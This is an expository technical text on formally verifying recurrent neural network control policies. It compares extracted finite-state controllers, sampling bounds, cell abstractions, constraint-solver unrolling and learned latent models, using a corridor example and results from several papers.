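Average fidelity, the share of steps on which the network and the controller agree, can be a poor guide to safety. A corridor run has four steps on average, and the two disagree in one run out of 64. They therefore agree on 99.6% of steps, but every disagreement causes an accident.

Conversely, if a robot can pass a table safely on either side, and the network always goes left where the controller always goes right, the bound is at least 1 and therefore useless, even though both policies are equally safe.

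The model checker's results help to distinguish these cases. Let $x(s, n, a)$ be the hazard probability if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the controller, which was in node $n$, chooses all later actions. If every run eventually ends, the difference between the policies is exactly

$$P_\pi - P_\sigma = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[ \sum_t \sum_a \big( \pi(a \mid \tau_t) - \sigma(a \mid n_t, z_t) \big)\, x(s_t, n_t, a) \right],$$

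where $n_t$ is the node the controller reaches when it follows the network's history. The inner sum is the change in risk if the network chooses one action and the controller takes over afterwards. Adding these changes along the run replaces the controller with the network one step at a time. The choice of side at the table contributes 0, and the wrong turn at the junction contributes 1.

An engineer can use the values $x(s,n,a)$ to decide where to test the network. In the corridor, these values show that a wrong action matters only at the junction, which suggests testing the network there after long corridors instead of waiting for a long corridor to occur by chance.

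### Estimating disagreement from simulations

There are usually far too many possible histories to compute these expectations exactly, so the engineer has to sample. The engineer runs the network $n$ times in the simulator, feeds the controller the same observations and actions, and flags every run in which the two disagree. If the policies are deterministic, checking for disagreement only requires comparing their actions.

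With random policies, actions drawn independently from the network and the controller would often differ even if their distributions were equal. The engineer can avoid this problem by flagging the network's action $a$ with probability $1 - \sigma(a \mid \tau)/\pi(a \mid \tau)$ if the controller is less likely than the network to choose it, and never otherwise. In the example where the network turns left with probability 0.6 and the controller with probability 0.5, the engineer flags a left turn with probability 1/6 and never flags a right turn. The overall probability of a flag is $0.6 \cdot 1/6 = 0.1$, which is the total-variation distance between the two distributions.

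If a run contains a disagreement with probability $q$, then $n$ runs contain none with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is below 5% once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$. After $n$ runs without a disagreement, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that $q$ is at most about $3/n$, and that the network's hazard probability is at most the controller's verified value plus $3/n$. For 100 such runs in the corridor, the bound on $q$ is 0.03, which is correctly above 1/64. A bound of 0.0001 requires 30,000 such runs.

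The runs must be new, because the extraction fits the controller to the recorded ones. They must also continue to the end, because if the simulator stops after 600 steps, the limit covers only those steps.

### Is the controller needed for this?

The same simulations show directly how often the network has an accident. If $n$ runs contain no accident, the network's hazard probability is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, and this bound requires neither a controller nor a model checker. The bound obtained through the controller is the verified value plus $3/n$, which is never lower. For rare accidents, the controller therefore adds nothing to what the engineer knows about the network.

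The controller does help if the hazard is more common. Suppose its verified hazard probability is 5% and 1,000 runs of the network contain no disagreement. The upper limit on the network's hazard probability is then 5.3%. Simulation alone would produce about 50 accidents, which gives a limit of about 6.3%. The controller gives a tighter limit because the model checker has already computed the risk of the behaviour the two policies share, so only the disagreements remain uncertain. This could help with a requirement such as "at most 6%". Showing that the network meets a requirement of one in a million still takes about three million runs without an accident.

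### Deploying the controller

The stronger reply to the sceptic is to deploy the controller instead of the network. The verified number then describes the policy that chooses the actions, and fidelity to the network no longer matters for safety. Lexpop takes this approach, using the network only to find a good controller. In the corridor, the controller is also safer than the network, because the extraction happened to repair the network's memory.

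This choice gives up the network's performance advantage, which was usually a few percent on Lexpop's single models and more on some of the model families. The engineer can't recover this advantage by running both policies and following the controller whenever they disagree, because that is the same as always following the controller.

Deploying the extracted controller also fixes the policy, so the engineer has to extract and check a new controller after any further training. The controller has no entry for an observation outside the model, whereas a network can often produce some action, though not necessarily a good one. The deployed software must also match the model in its details, updating the memory at the same point in each step and drawing random actions with the stated probabilities.

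### Errors in the environment model

Deploying the controller does not help if the model of the environment is wrong. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say the most significant barrier to certifying a system is establishing that the formal model agrees with the earlier design assumptions.

They describe a self-driving car whose components were each simple to build but could fail in combination. The steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the car could therefore leave its planned path and head for the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which restricted the steering further, and the car could end up stuck and stuttering in the intersection. A model in which the car always follows its planned path omits this failure, so checking that model cannot find it.

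The coupling bound extends to such errors. Let $T$ be the transition probabilities in the model and $T'$ those in the real environment. The two runs can now also separate because the environments move differently, which adds a second term:

$$\left| P^{\,\mathrm{real}}_\pi - P^{\,\mathrm{model}}_\sigma \right| \leq \mathbb{E}\!\left[ \sum_t \big( d(\tau_t) + e(s_t, a_t) \big) \right], \quad e(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} \left| T'(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a) \right|.$$

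The expectation is over the network's runs in the real environment. If the engineer deploys the controller, $d$ is 0 and only the model error $e$ remains. An event missing from the model adds its full probability to $e$ at every step where it can happen.

This bound can be very loose. For example, the forgetful corridor controller loses the signal with probability 0.1 per step. If the agent really leaves the corridor with probability 0.4 per step instead of 0.5, the model error is 0.1 at each corridor step. The agent spends 2.5 steps there on average, so the bound is 0.25. The interval check of the same controller gave a worst case of 0.109 instead of 0.091, a difference of only 0.018. Intervals are therefore the better choice when the engineer knows which probabilities are uncertain.

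The verified 0 for the controller that never forgets is more robust because it doesn't depend on exact probabilities. It fails only if the real environment has transitions that the model lacks.

### Models learned from data

Hudák and colleagues assume a fully specified model, but in many applications engineers have to estimate the transition probabilities. A common approach is to count how often each transition occurs, put a confidence interval around each frequency, and check the controller in the resulting interval model. The guarantee then contains two probabilities, for example "with 95% confidence in the data, the hazard probability is at most 2%".

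All the intervals must be correct at the same time, which makes them wider. With 1,000 intervals, each needs 99.995% confidence to guarantee 95% confidence that all of them are correct. The upper limit on the probability of a transition that never occurred in $n$ trials then rises from about $3/n$ to about $9.9/n$. In a partially observable environment, the engineer also needs to know the true state while collecting the data, which usually requires extra sensors or manual labels.

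Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, get much tighter estimates by using parameters that several transitions share. If a robot's wheels slip with the same probability on 100 floor tiles, 50 trials on each tile can be pooled into 5,000 trials for estimating that probability, and the interval is about ten times narrower than for a single tile. The model then assumes that the tiles are alike, which is false if even one of them is wet.

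Rare transitions are a harder problem. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) examines whether samples can prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. Its certificate assigns each state a number that, outside the target, falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average. The paper proves that no algorithm can reliably learn or check such a certificate using a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired confidence.

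The counterexample has three states. In one of them, the agent moves to the target with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays where it is. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the agent eventually reaches the target, and if $\varepsilon$ is 0, it never does, but the samples look the same until the first success. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a learner needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the learner can't determine in advance how many samples are enough.

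A known lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities solves this problem. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 300 attempts have less than a 5% chance of missing a particular one. Akshay and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate learned model then gives a certificate that also holds in the true environment. In their experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the model was less accurate than the theorem requires. However, the lower bound has to come from knowledge of the environment because it cannot be confirmed from samples. Assuming such a bound is reasonable for a die or a communication protocol, but harder to justify for a road.

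The same issue affects interval models. If a transition's probability interval starts at 0, the transition may not exist, and requirements about behaviour that never ends can depend on whether it does. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification reduces to ordinary MDP analysis if every transition is either impossible or has a positive lower bound. The paper also develops algorithms for interval models and derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

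### Cameras and other continuous sensors

The finite-state controllers in Lexpop take observations from a finite list, so a robot with a camera needs an encoder that turns each image into one of finitely many symbols, such as "obstacle" or "clear". Koul and colleagues' observation bottleneck is one such encoder. To build the composed model, the engineer also needs the probability of each symbol in each environment state, which depends on lighting, weather and the encoder's errors.

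Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, estimate these probabilities for a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle, which a neural network detects in camera images. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. They then widen the intervals, because a detector may work better at one end of a bin than at the other. Finally, they check the resulting interval model in PRISM.

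Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 detection results in a driving simulator. In 500 separate test runs, the car crashed 330 times. For every bin width they tried, their verified interval contained the whole confidence interval for the true safety probability. Results from a simpler model, which used a single estimated probability per bin as in earlier work, never contained the true value. The guarantee assumes that detection varies within a bin no more than a fitted curve suggests, which they found to be largely true in their tests.

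The model also treats each detection as a new random event that depends only on the car's current state, but real detection errors may persist from one image to the next. If a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images independently, it misses ten in a row with probability $10^{-10}$. If it instead misses every image on the 10% of days with fog, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1. Adding the weather to the environment state would fix this, provided the engineer thinks to include it.

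Even a good perception model may stop being valid in a new place. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that moves towards a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. They verified a success probability of at least 0.58. When they added a constant error to the estimates, the actual success rate fell to between 2.5% and 51%, depending on the size of the error.

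To detect such changes, Peper and colleagues collect data in the new environment and compute, for each state, how likely its error distribution is to lie within the verified intervals. Their theorem applies to the most conservative version of this test, which would naturally use the worst state's score. They use the median instead because states with little data get very low scores. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the unchanged environment and 0 in all ten altered ones. However, the median can miss a problem that affects fewer than half of the states, such as those just in front of a barrier. They also left out smaller errors they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the verified model, so the test's ability to detect mild changes remains unknown.

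An alternative approach compares two controllers directly, without modelling perception. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) train small networks, which receive the true state, to imitate a larger network that receives images. They compute the sets of states that can be reached under the small networks, then enlarge these sets to allow for the difference between the controllers. To measure that difference, they run both controllers from randomly chosen starting states and record the largest distance between the two trajectories in each pair of runs. With 99 pairs, there is at least a 95% probability that the largest distance in a new pair will not exceed the 95th smallest recorded distance.

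This transfers a guarantee from a simple controller to the original network, but only for a random starting state and with limited confidence. The sceptic's objection applies here too, since the same runs show how often the image network reaches its goal. Geng and colleagues also assume that each state always produces the same image, and they test how sensitive the results are to noise. They criticize an earlier approach that verified a controller together with an image-generating neural network, because its result depends on how realistic the generated images are.

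Researchers can also analyse an image-based network without a simpler substitute. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes bounds on the states such a controller can reach, for colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. On three standard control tasks, the bounds were useful for several steps but grew looser over longer periods. The controllers tested were feedforward networks, which have no memory.

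## Bounds that hold for the network itself

An engineer who deploys the recurrent network itself, rather than a controller extracted from it, needs a bound that covers the network's own memory. One method divides the hidden states into cells and keeps every transition the network might make between them. Another gives a constraint solver the network's equations for a fixed number of steps. Researchers have also learned small models of the whole process, with a bound on the models' error, but that bound covers a simplified policy rather than the original network.

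### Keeping every possible transition

An engineer can divide the range of the hidden state into finitely many cells. For each cell and observation, the engineer then works out which cells one update can reach from anywhere in the cell, and which actions the network might take there. If there are several possibilities, the model keeps them all as open choices, like the missing table entries in the section on composition. The result is an MDP whose states pair an environment state with a cell. It is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the network and possibly others.

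The highest hazard probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the network's. To see why, imagine an opponent who makes all the open choices. One strategy available to the opponent is to copy the network. The opponent keeps track of the exact hidden state, which the observations so far determine, always moves to the cell that contains it, and picks actions with the network's own probabilities. The environment then behaves exactly as it does under the network $\pi$, so this strategy has the network's hazard probability. The maximum over all strategies $\sigma$ cannot be lower:

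$$P_\pi(\lozenge\, \mathit{hazard}) \;\leq\; \max_\sigma P_\sigma(\lozenge\, \mathit{hazard}).$$

In a finite MDP, the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching a target over all strategies bound the network's probability from above and below, because one of those strategies copies the network. Copying it takes memory and perhaps randomness, but the best strategy for reaching the target needs neither, so an ordinary model checker can find the maximum.

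The last layer of a network that samples its actions usually gives every action a positive probability, so an opponent free to choose among them could take any action. The engineer can instead compute a range for each action's probability within a cell and check the resulting interval model.

### The corridor network in cells

In the corridor example, the network's memory $h$ starts at 1 for "left" or $-1$ for "right" and is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. The network turns left only if $h$ exceeds 0.3, and its true hazard probability is 1/64.

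The quantizer in that example rounded $h$ to $-1$, 0 or 1, giving three cells with cuts at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. With these cells, the over-approximation gives a bound of 1. After a "left" signal, one corridor step maps the top cell to the range 0.4 to 0.8. This range overlaps the middle cell, so the opponent can move there immediately. The middle cell contains numbers on both sides of 0.3, so the opponent can also choose the wrong turn. After a "right" signal, the opponent moves up from the bottom cell to the middle one and turns left. The real $h$ never changes sign, but the middle cell contains both positive and negative values.

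The lowest hazard probability with these three cells is 0, since the opponent can also stay in the outer cells. Keeping every transition therefore gives a range from 0 to 1, which is correct for the network but useless. If the engineer instead keeps one transition per cell, as the extraction did, the same cells give a verified probability of 0.

Better cuts help a lot. Let one cell cover everything from $-1$ to 0, and cut the positive numbers at 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on down to $0.8^6$, or about 0.262. Each positive cell then shrinks exactly onto the next one, and the lowest shrinks into itself, so the opponent has no choice of cell. The non-positive cell also stays within itself and always turns right, so a "right" signal never leads to an accident. The only remaining choice is in the cell from 0.262 to 0.328, which straddles the threshold of 0.3. The network enters it at the fifth corridor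 step, so the opponent can cause an accident whenever the agent spends at least five steps in the corridor. The bound is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

To remove that last choice, the engineer can start from the threshold and work backwards. A number ends up at 0.3 after one step if it was $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ before, and at 0.375 if it was 0.469. Continuing in this way gives cuts at 0.3, 0.375, 0.469, 0.586, 0.732 and 0.916, the preimages of the threshold under the update. The next would be 1.14, which is outside the range. The table compares the two sets of cells after a "left" signal:

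| Corridor steps | $h$ | Cell with cuts at powers of 0.8 | Possible turns | Cell with cuts at preimages of 0.3 | Possible turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.328 to 0.410 | left | 0.375 to 0.469 | left |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.262 to 0.328 | left or right | 0.3 to 0.375 | left |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0 to 0.262 | right | −1 to 0.3 | right |

With the new cuts, an accident requires at least six corridor steps, and the bound is exactly 1/64. All numbers in a cell now lead to the same turn and next cell. A grouping with this property is a bisimulation, and the finite model it produces behaves exactly like the original.

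This partition has seven cells, one fewer than the partition that gave 1/32. Twenty equal cells of width 0.1 also give only 1/32, so the position of the cuts can matter more than their number.

### Why the number of cells explodes

Working backwards from the threshold worked because the corridor has a single update rule and its preimages soon left the range. If two observations updated $h$ differently, each cut could have two preimages, and $k$ rounds could produce $2^k$ new cuts. The process may also never end. When the hidden state has many dimensions, each cut is a surface, and the update can bend it into a shape that takes many pieces to describe.

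A regular grid is easier to build, but its size grows exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state. Dividing each of $d$ numbers into $m$ intervals gives $m^d$ cells. The Atari policies of Koul and colleagues had 32 numbers in their hidden state, so two intervals for each would give 4.3 billion cells, and seven would give about $10^{27}$, before pairing them with environment states. The model checker needs only the cells that the network can reach, which are usually far fewer. But a coarse grid creates many false transitions, and any of them can make more cells reachable.

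Computing where a cell goes is another source of false transitions. The fastest methods enclose the result in a box, which records a range for each number but not how the numbers depend on one another. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, illustrate the problem with a tiny recurrent network. It receives two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and updates its memory $z$, which starts at 0, by

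$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big),$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with 0. The first inner term can never exceed the second, so $z$ stays at 0 forever. The box method sees only that the first is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so its upper limit on $z$ rises by 1 at every step. It can prove that $z \leq 2$ after two steps but not after three.

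### Unrolling the network

A constraint solver can avoid these false behaviours by working with the network's exact equations. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this by unrolling a recurrent network that runs for $t$ steps into an equivalent network without loops, which has one copy of the recurrent layer for each step. If all the units are ReLUs, each has two modes, zero or linear, so linear constraints can describe the whole network with a binary variable for each unit's mode. The method adds constraints for the environment, the starting states and a violation of the requirement, and passes them all to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. A solution is a concrete run that violates the requirement, and if there is none, the requirement holds for every run of that length.

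The test case was a network with 16 hidden units that had to keep a pendulum upright. The solver checked whether the pendulum could fall more than a given angle to the left within a fixed number of steps. For three steps and a limit of 0.045 radians, it found a run in which the pendulum started upright and at rest, the agent kept pushing it the same way, and the pendulum reached 0.046 radians. Such a run is more useful than a bare probability to someone who wants to retrain the agent.

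The longest horizon tested was eight steps, and the network was unrolled in two ways. With the first, which transforms all observations at the start and carries the results through the copies of the network, the eight-step checks took between four and twelve minutes. They took less than a second with the second, which leaves each observation unchanged until the step that needs it and so reduces the number of variables from 11,130 to 4,970.

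Unrolling scales poorly. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a network with $n$ memory units for $t$ steps adds $(t-1) \cdot n$ units, and verification becomes exponentially harder as the network grows. Akintunde and colleagues also add a separate unrolled network for every time step, with one copy of the layer for the first step, two for the second and so on. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, remove this duplication by defining each hidden state in terms of the previous one.

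Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti add a quick box calculation before the exact one. It often shows that a unit can be in only one of its two modes, which removes a yes-or-no variable. They timed all three methods on Lunar Lander, with a policy that had two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The requirement was that the lander's tilt stay below a limit after a given number of steps. These are the times for a limit of $\pi/30$, or six degrees:

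| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Hosseini and colleagues report a speed-up of around an order of magnitude over the 2023 method at longer horizons, but in their table the new method was only 1.3 to 4 times as fast from four steps on. The large gains were at the first few steps, where boxes alone were enough. At five steps, the new method was more than a hundred times as fast as full unrolling.

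Ten steps are still a small part of a landing, which usually takes hundreds. On a pendulum task, checking a policy with 20 recurrent units to a depth of 19 or 20 steps took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. In a task with several agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The exactness of these methods also depends on the equations. The environments involve trigonometric functions, which the researchers replace with piecewise-linear approximations. These can be arbitrarily precise, but the proof applies only to the approximated environment unless the constraints include the approximation error. The same is true of an LSTM, such as the network of Carr and colleagues, because its activation functions are smooth rather than piecewise linear like ReLUs.

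### Requirements without a time limit

A proof that covers ten steps does not cover the eleventh. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every requirement that has no time limit, but an invariant can settle some of them. An invariant is a set of environment and hidden states that contains every starting state and that no update can leave, so if every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever.

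In the corridor, the cell from $-1$ to 0 is an invariant after a "right" signal, which proves that the network retains the signal. No invariant can prove this for a "left" signal, because the network eventually loses it.

Hosseini and Lomuscio proposed an invariant check for recurrent agents in 2023, and the 2025 paper tested a more general one on Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The check proved that a policy with two layers of 16 units, starting from the centre with the pole upright, keeps the pole within each of the four angle limits tested, the tightest being 4.5 degrees. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. A policy with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to check, and two of its four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. Finding an invariant apparently depends on how regular a policy's behaviour is as well as on its size.

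### Adding probabilities to an unrolled network

None of these constraint methods computes a probability. Akintunde and colleagues assume a deterministic environment. The later papers allow several possible next states, for example because of wind, but the requirement must hold for all of them. For the corridor network, a solver would report that an accident is possible after six corridor steps even if the probability were one in a billion.

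A proof for a limited number of steps still gives a probability bound if the engineer knows the distribution of run lengths. Suppose a solver proves that the corridor network is safe for up to five corridor steps. An accident can then happen only in a longer corridor. The probability of a longer corridor is $(1/2)^5$, so the hazard probability is at most 1/32.

When there are finitely many observations, the engineer can do better without a solver. Each observation history produces exactly one hidden state, so a program can run the network on every history up to a fixed length and add up the probabilities of the accidents. Going up to eight corridor steps in the example, the network has an accident after a "left" signal if the corridor takes six, seven or eight steps:

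$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{64} + \tfrac{1}{128} + \tfrac{1}{256}\right) = \tfrac{7}{512}.$$

The program has not examined longer corridors, which have probability 1/256, or 2/512, and might all end in accidents. The hazard probability is therefore between 7/512 and 9/512, and each further step halves the gap between the bounds around the true value of 8/512. This works for any network, including an LSTM, because the program only has to run it. But with six possible observations at every step, ten steps give up to 60 million histories, so the method suits short tasks with few observations.

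### Learning a small model and bounding its error

The methods described so far need a model of the environment. Delgrange and his co-authors instead learn a finite model from the agent's experience and estimate how wrong that model may be.

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) starts with a policy trained in an environment with continuous states. An autoencoder learns a map $\phi$ from each state to one of finitely many codes, a table of transition probabilities $\bar P$ between the codes, and a distilled policy $\bar\pi$ that chooses actions from the code alone. The distilled policy can run in the real environment, where the encoder first maps each state to its code, and in the learned model, where a model checker can analyse it.

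The error estimate relies on the transition loss. For each state and action that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment, one compares the true distribution over the next code with the learned one. The loss is the average total-variation distance between the two:

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[ d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)\Big].$$

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the discounted probability of reaching the hazard after action $a$ in state $s$, where an accident $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$, and let $\bar Q$ be the same quantity in the learned model. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

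$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big|\, Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a) \,\big| \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the discounted counterpart of the coupling bound in the previous section. The real process and the model can diverge at each step with average probability $L_P$, and the discounts $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the distilled policy has no memory. The process must also keep returning to the same states in a stable long-run pattern, as episodic tasks do when they reset, and the encoder must never assign the same code to a safe state and a hazardous one. The average error weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so it can hide a large error in an important state. If episodes last 100 steps, the initial state accounts for about one step in 100, so an average error of 0.01 could mean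 an error of 1 at the start of every episode.

Delgrange and colleagues estimate the loss from recorded steps, and about 22,000 steps are enough to get within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound multiplies the loss by 99, so estimating the bound itself to within 0.01 would take about 215 million steps.

The estimated loss can also be large even when the model is exactly right. The exact loss is hard to compute from samples, so the estimate uses an upper bound on it, the average of one minus the probability that the model gave to the code that actually came next. Suppose the next code depends on a fair coin and the model has learned this perfectly. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 1/2, because the model gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. The bound on the error is then 49.5. The estimate can be small only if the environment is nearly deterministic at the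 level of the codes.

### What the bound gives in practice

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) introduced an autoencoder that directly minimizes a distance that includes the transition loss. The earlier autoencoder optimized a substitute for the losses and tended to map everything to very few codes. The new one distilled policies up to ten times faster. On five standard control tasks, its models had between 512 and 16,384 latent states, and the distilled policies performed as well as the originals.

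The proven error bounds were nevertheless far too large to be informative. The high-confidence limits on the transition loss ranged from 0.13 for Lunar Lander to 0.65 for Acrobot. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for verification, these limits give error bounds of 13 and 64, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The loss would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to rule anything out. The models may well be much more accurate than the bounds guarantee.

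Discounting also makes the verified numbers hard to interpret. For Cart Pole, the discounted failure probability in the learned model was 0.032. A failure at step 200 has a weight of only 0.13, so if all failures occurred at that step, the undiscounted failure probability would be 0.24.

The sceptic's objection from the previous section applies here too, since 220 recorded episodes without an accident would already bound the distilled policy's accident probability at about 1.4% per episode with 95% confidence. The learned model is more useful for exploring many requirements than for proving one.

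Delgrange and colleagues make clear that their bounds hold only for the distilled policy. In this respect, their method is like deploying an extracted controller, but their bounds also cover the error of the environment model, which extraction takes as given.

In principle, the theorem could cover a recurrent network directly by treating the environment state and the hidden state as a single state, and the network's choices as part of the transition probabilities. The network would not need to be distilled, and the bound would compare its real behaviour with a finite Markov chain. This remains untested, because the policies in the two papers' experiments had no memory. The result would also still be discounted and averaged.

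### Learned beliefs under partial observability

*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange et al., 2023) extends the approach to POMDPs. Their agent learns a latent model and a network that updates an approximate belief over the latent states after every action and observation. The policy acts on this belief. The paper assumes that the agent can see the true state during training, which is realistic in a simulator, and that every episode eventually resets.

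Their theorem bounds the average difference between the policy's expected discounted reward $V$ in the real environment and its value $\bar V$ in the latent model, over the histories $h$ that the agent encounters:

$$\mathbb{E}_h \big| V(h) - \bar V(h) \big| \leq \frac{L_R + L_R^{\varphi} + R^* L_\tau + \gamma K \big(L_P + L_P^{\varphi} + L_\tau + L_O\big)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad K = \frac{R^*}{1-\gamma}.$$

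Here $R^*$ is the largest reward in the latent model. $L_R$, $L_P$ and $L_O$ measure the errors in its rewards, transitions and observations, and $L_\tau$ measures how far the learned belief is from the exact one. $L_R^{\varphi}$ and $L_P^{\varphi}$ compare the model's predictions from the true state with its predictions from a state sampled from the belief.

The factor $1-\gamma$ now appears twice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R^* = 1$, the value is at most 100, and a total of 0.001 for the four losses in the bracket adds 9.9 to the bound. The two comparison terms also stay positive for a perfect model whenever the agent is uncertain about the state. If it correctly believes that two states are equally likely, a random draw from the belief is wrong half the time, so $L_P^{\varphi}$ is 1/2 at that step if the two states lead to different places. If this happens at one step in ten, it adds 495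 to the bound.

The theorem covers agents trained with Avalos and colleagues' method, not a recurrent network already trained another way. The belief is also a vector of real numbers, so a model checker would again face a continuous state space. Avalos and colleagues list formally verifiable policies for POMDPs as future work.

The table lists what each method guarantees:

| Method | What it guarantees | For which policy | How certain it is |
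|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with all transitions kept | Upper and lower bounds on the hazard probability in a known environment model | The recurrent network | Certain, if the computed transitions include every real one |
| Unrolling and constraint solving | No accident within a fixed number of steps, or an example of one, without probabilities | The recurrent network | Certain for the piecewise-linear equations |
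| Invariants | No accident at any time | The recurrent network | Certain if the search finds one, but it may not |
| Running every history up to a fixed length | Upper and lower bounds on the hazard probability in a known environment model | The recurrent network | Certain, but the gap is wide if runs are long |
| Latent model of a fully observed environment | A limit on the average error in discounted hazard probabilities | The distilled, memoryless policy | Holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but was too loose to be informative in the experiments |
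| Latent model with learned beliefs | A limit on the average error in discounted reward | A policy trained on those beliefs | Depends on losses that the engineer has to estimate |
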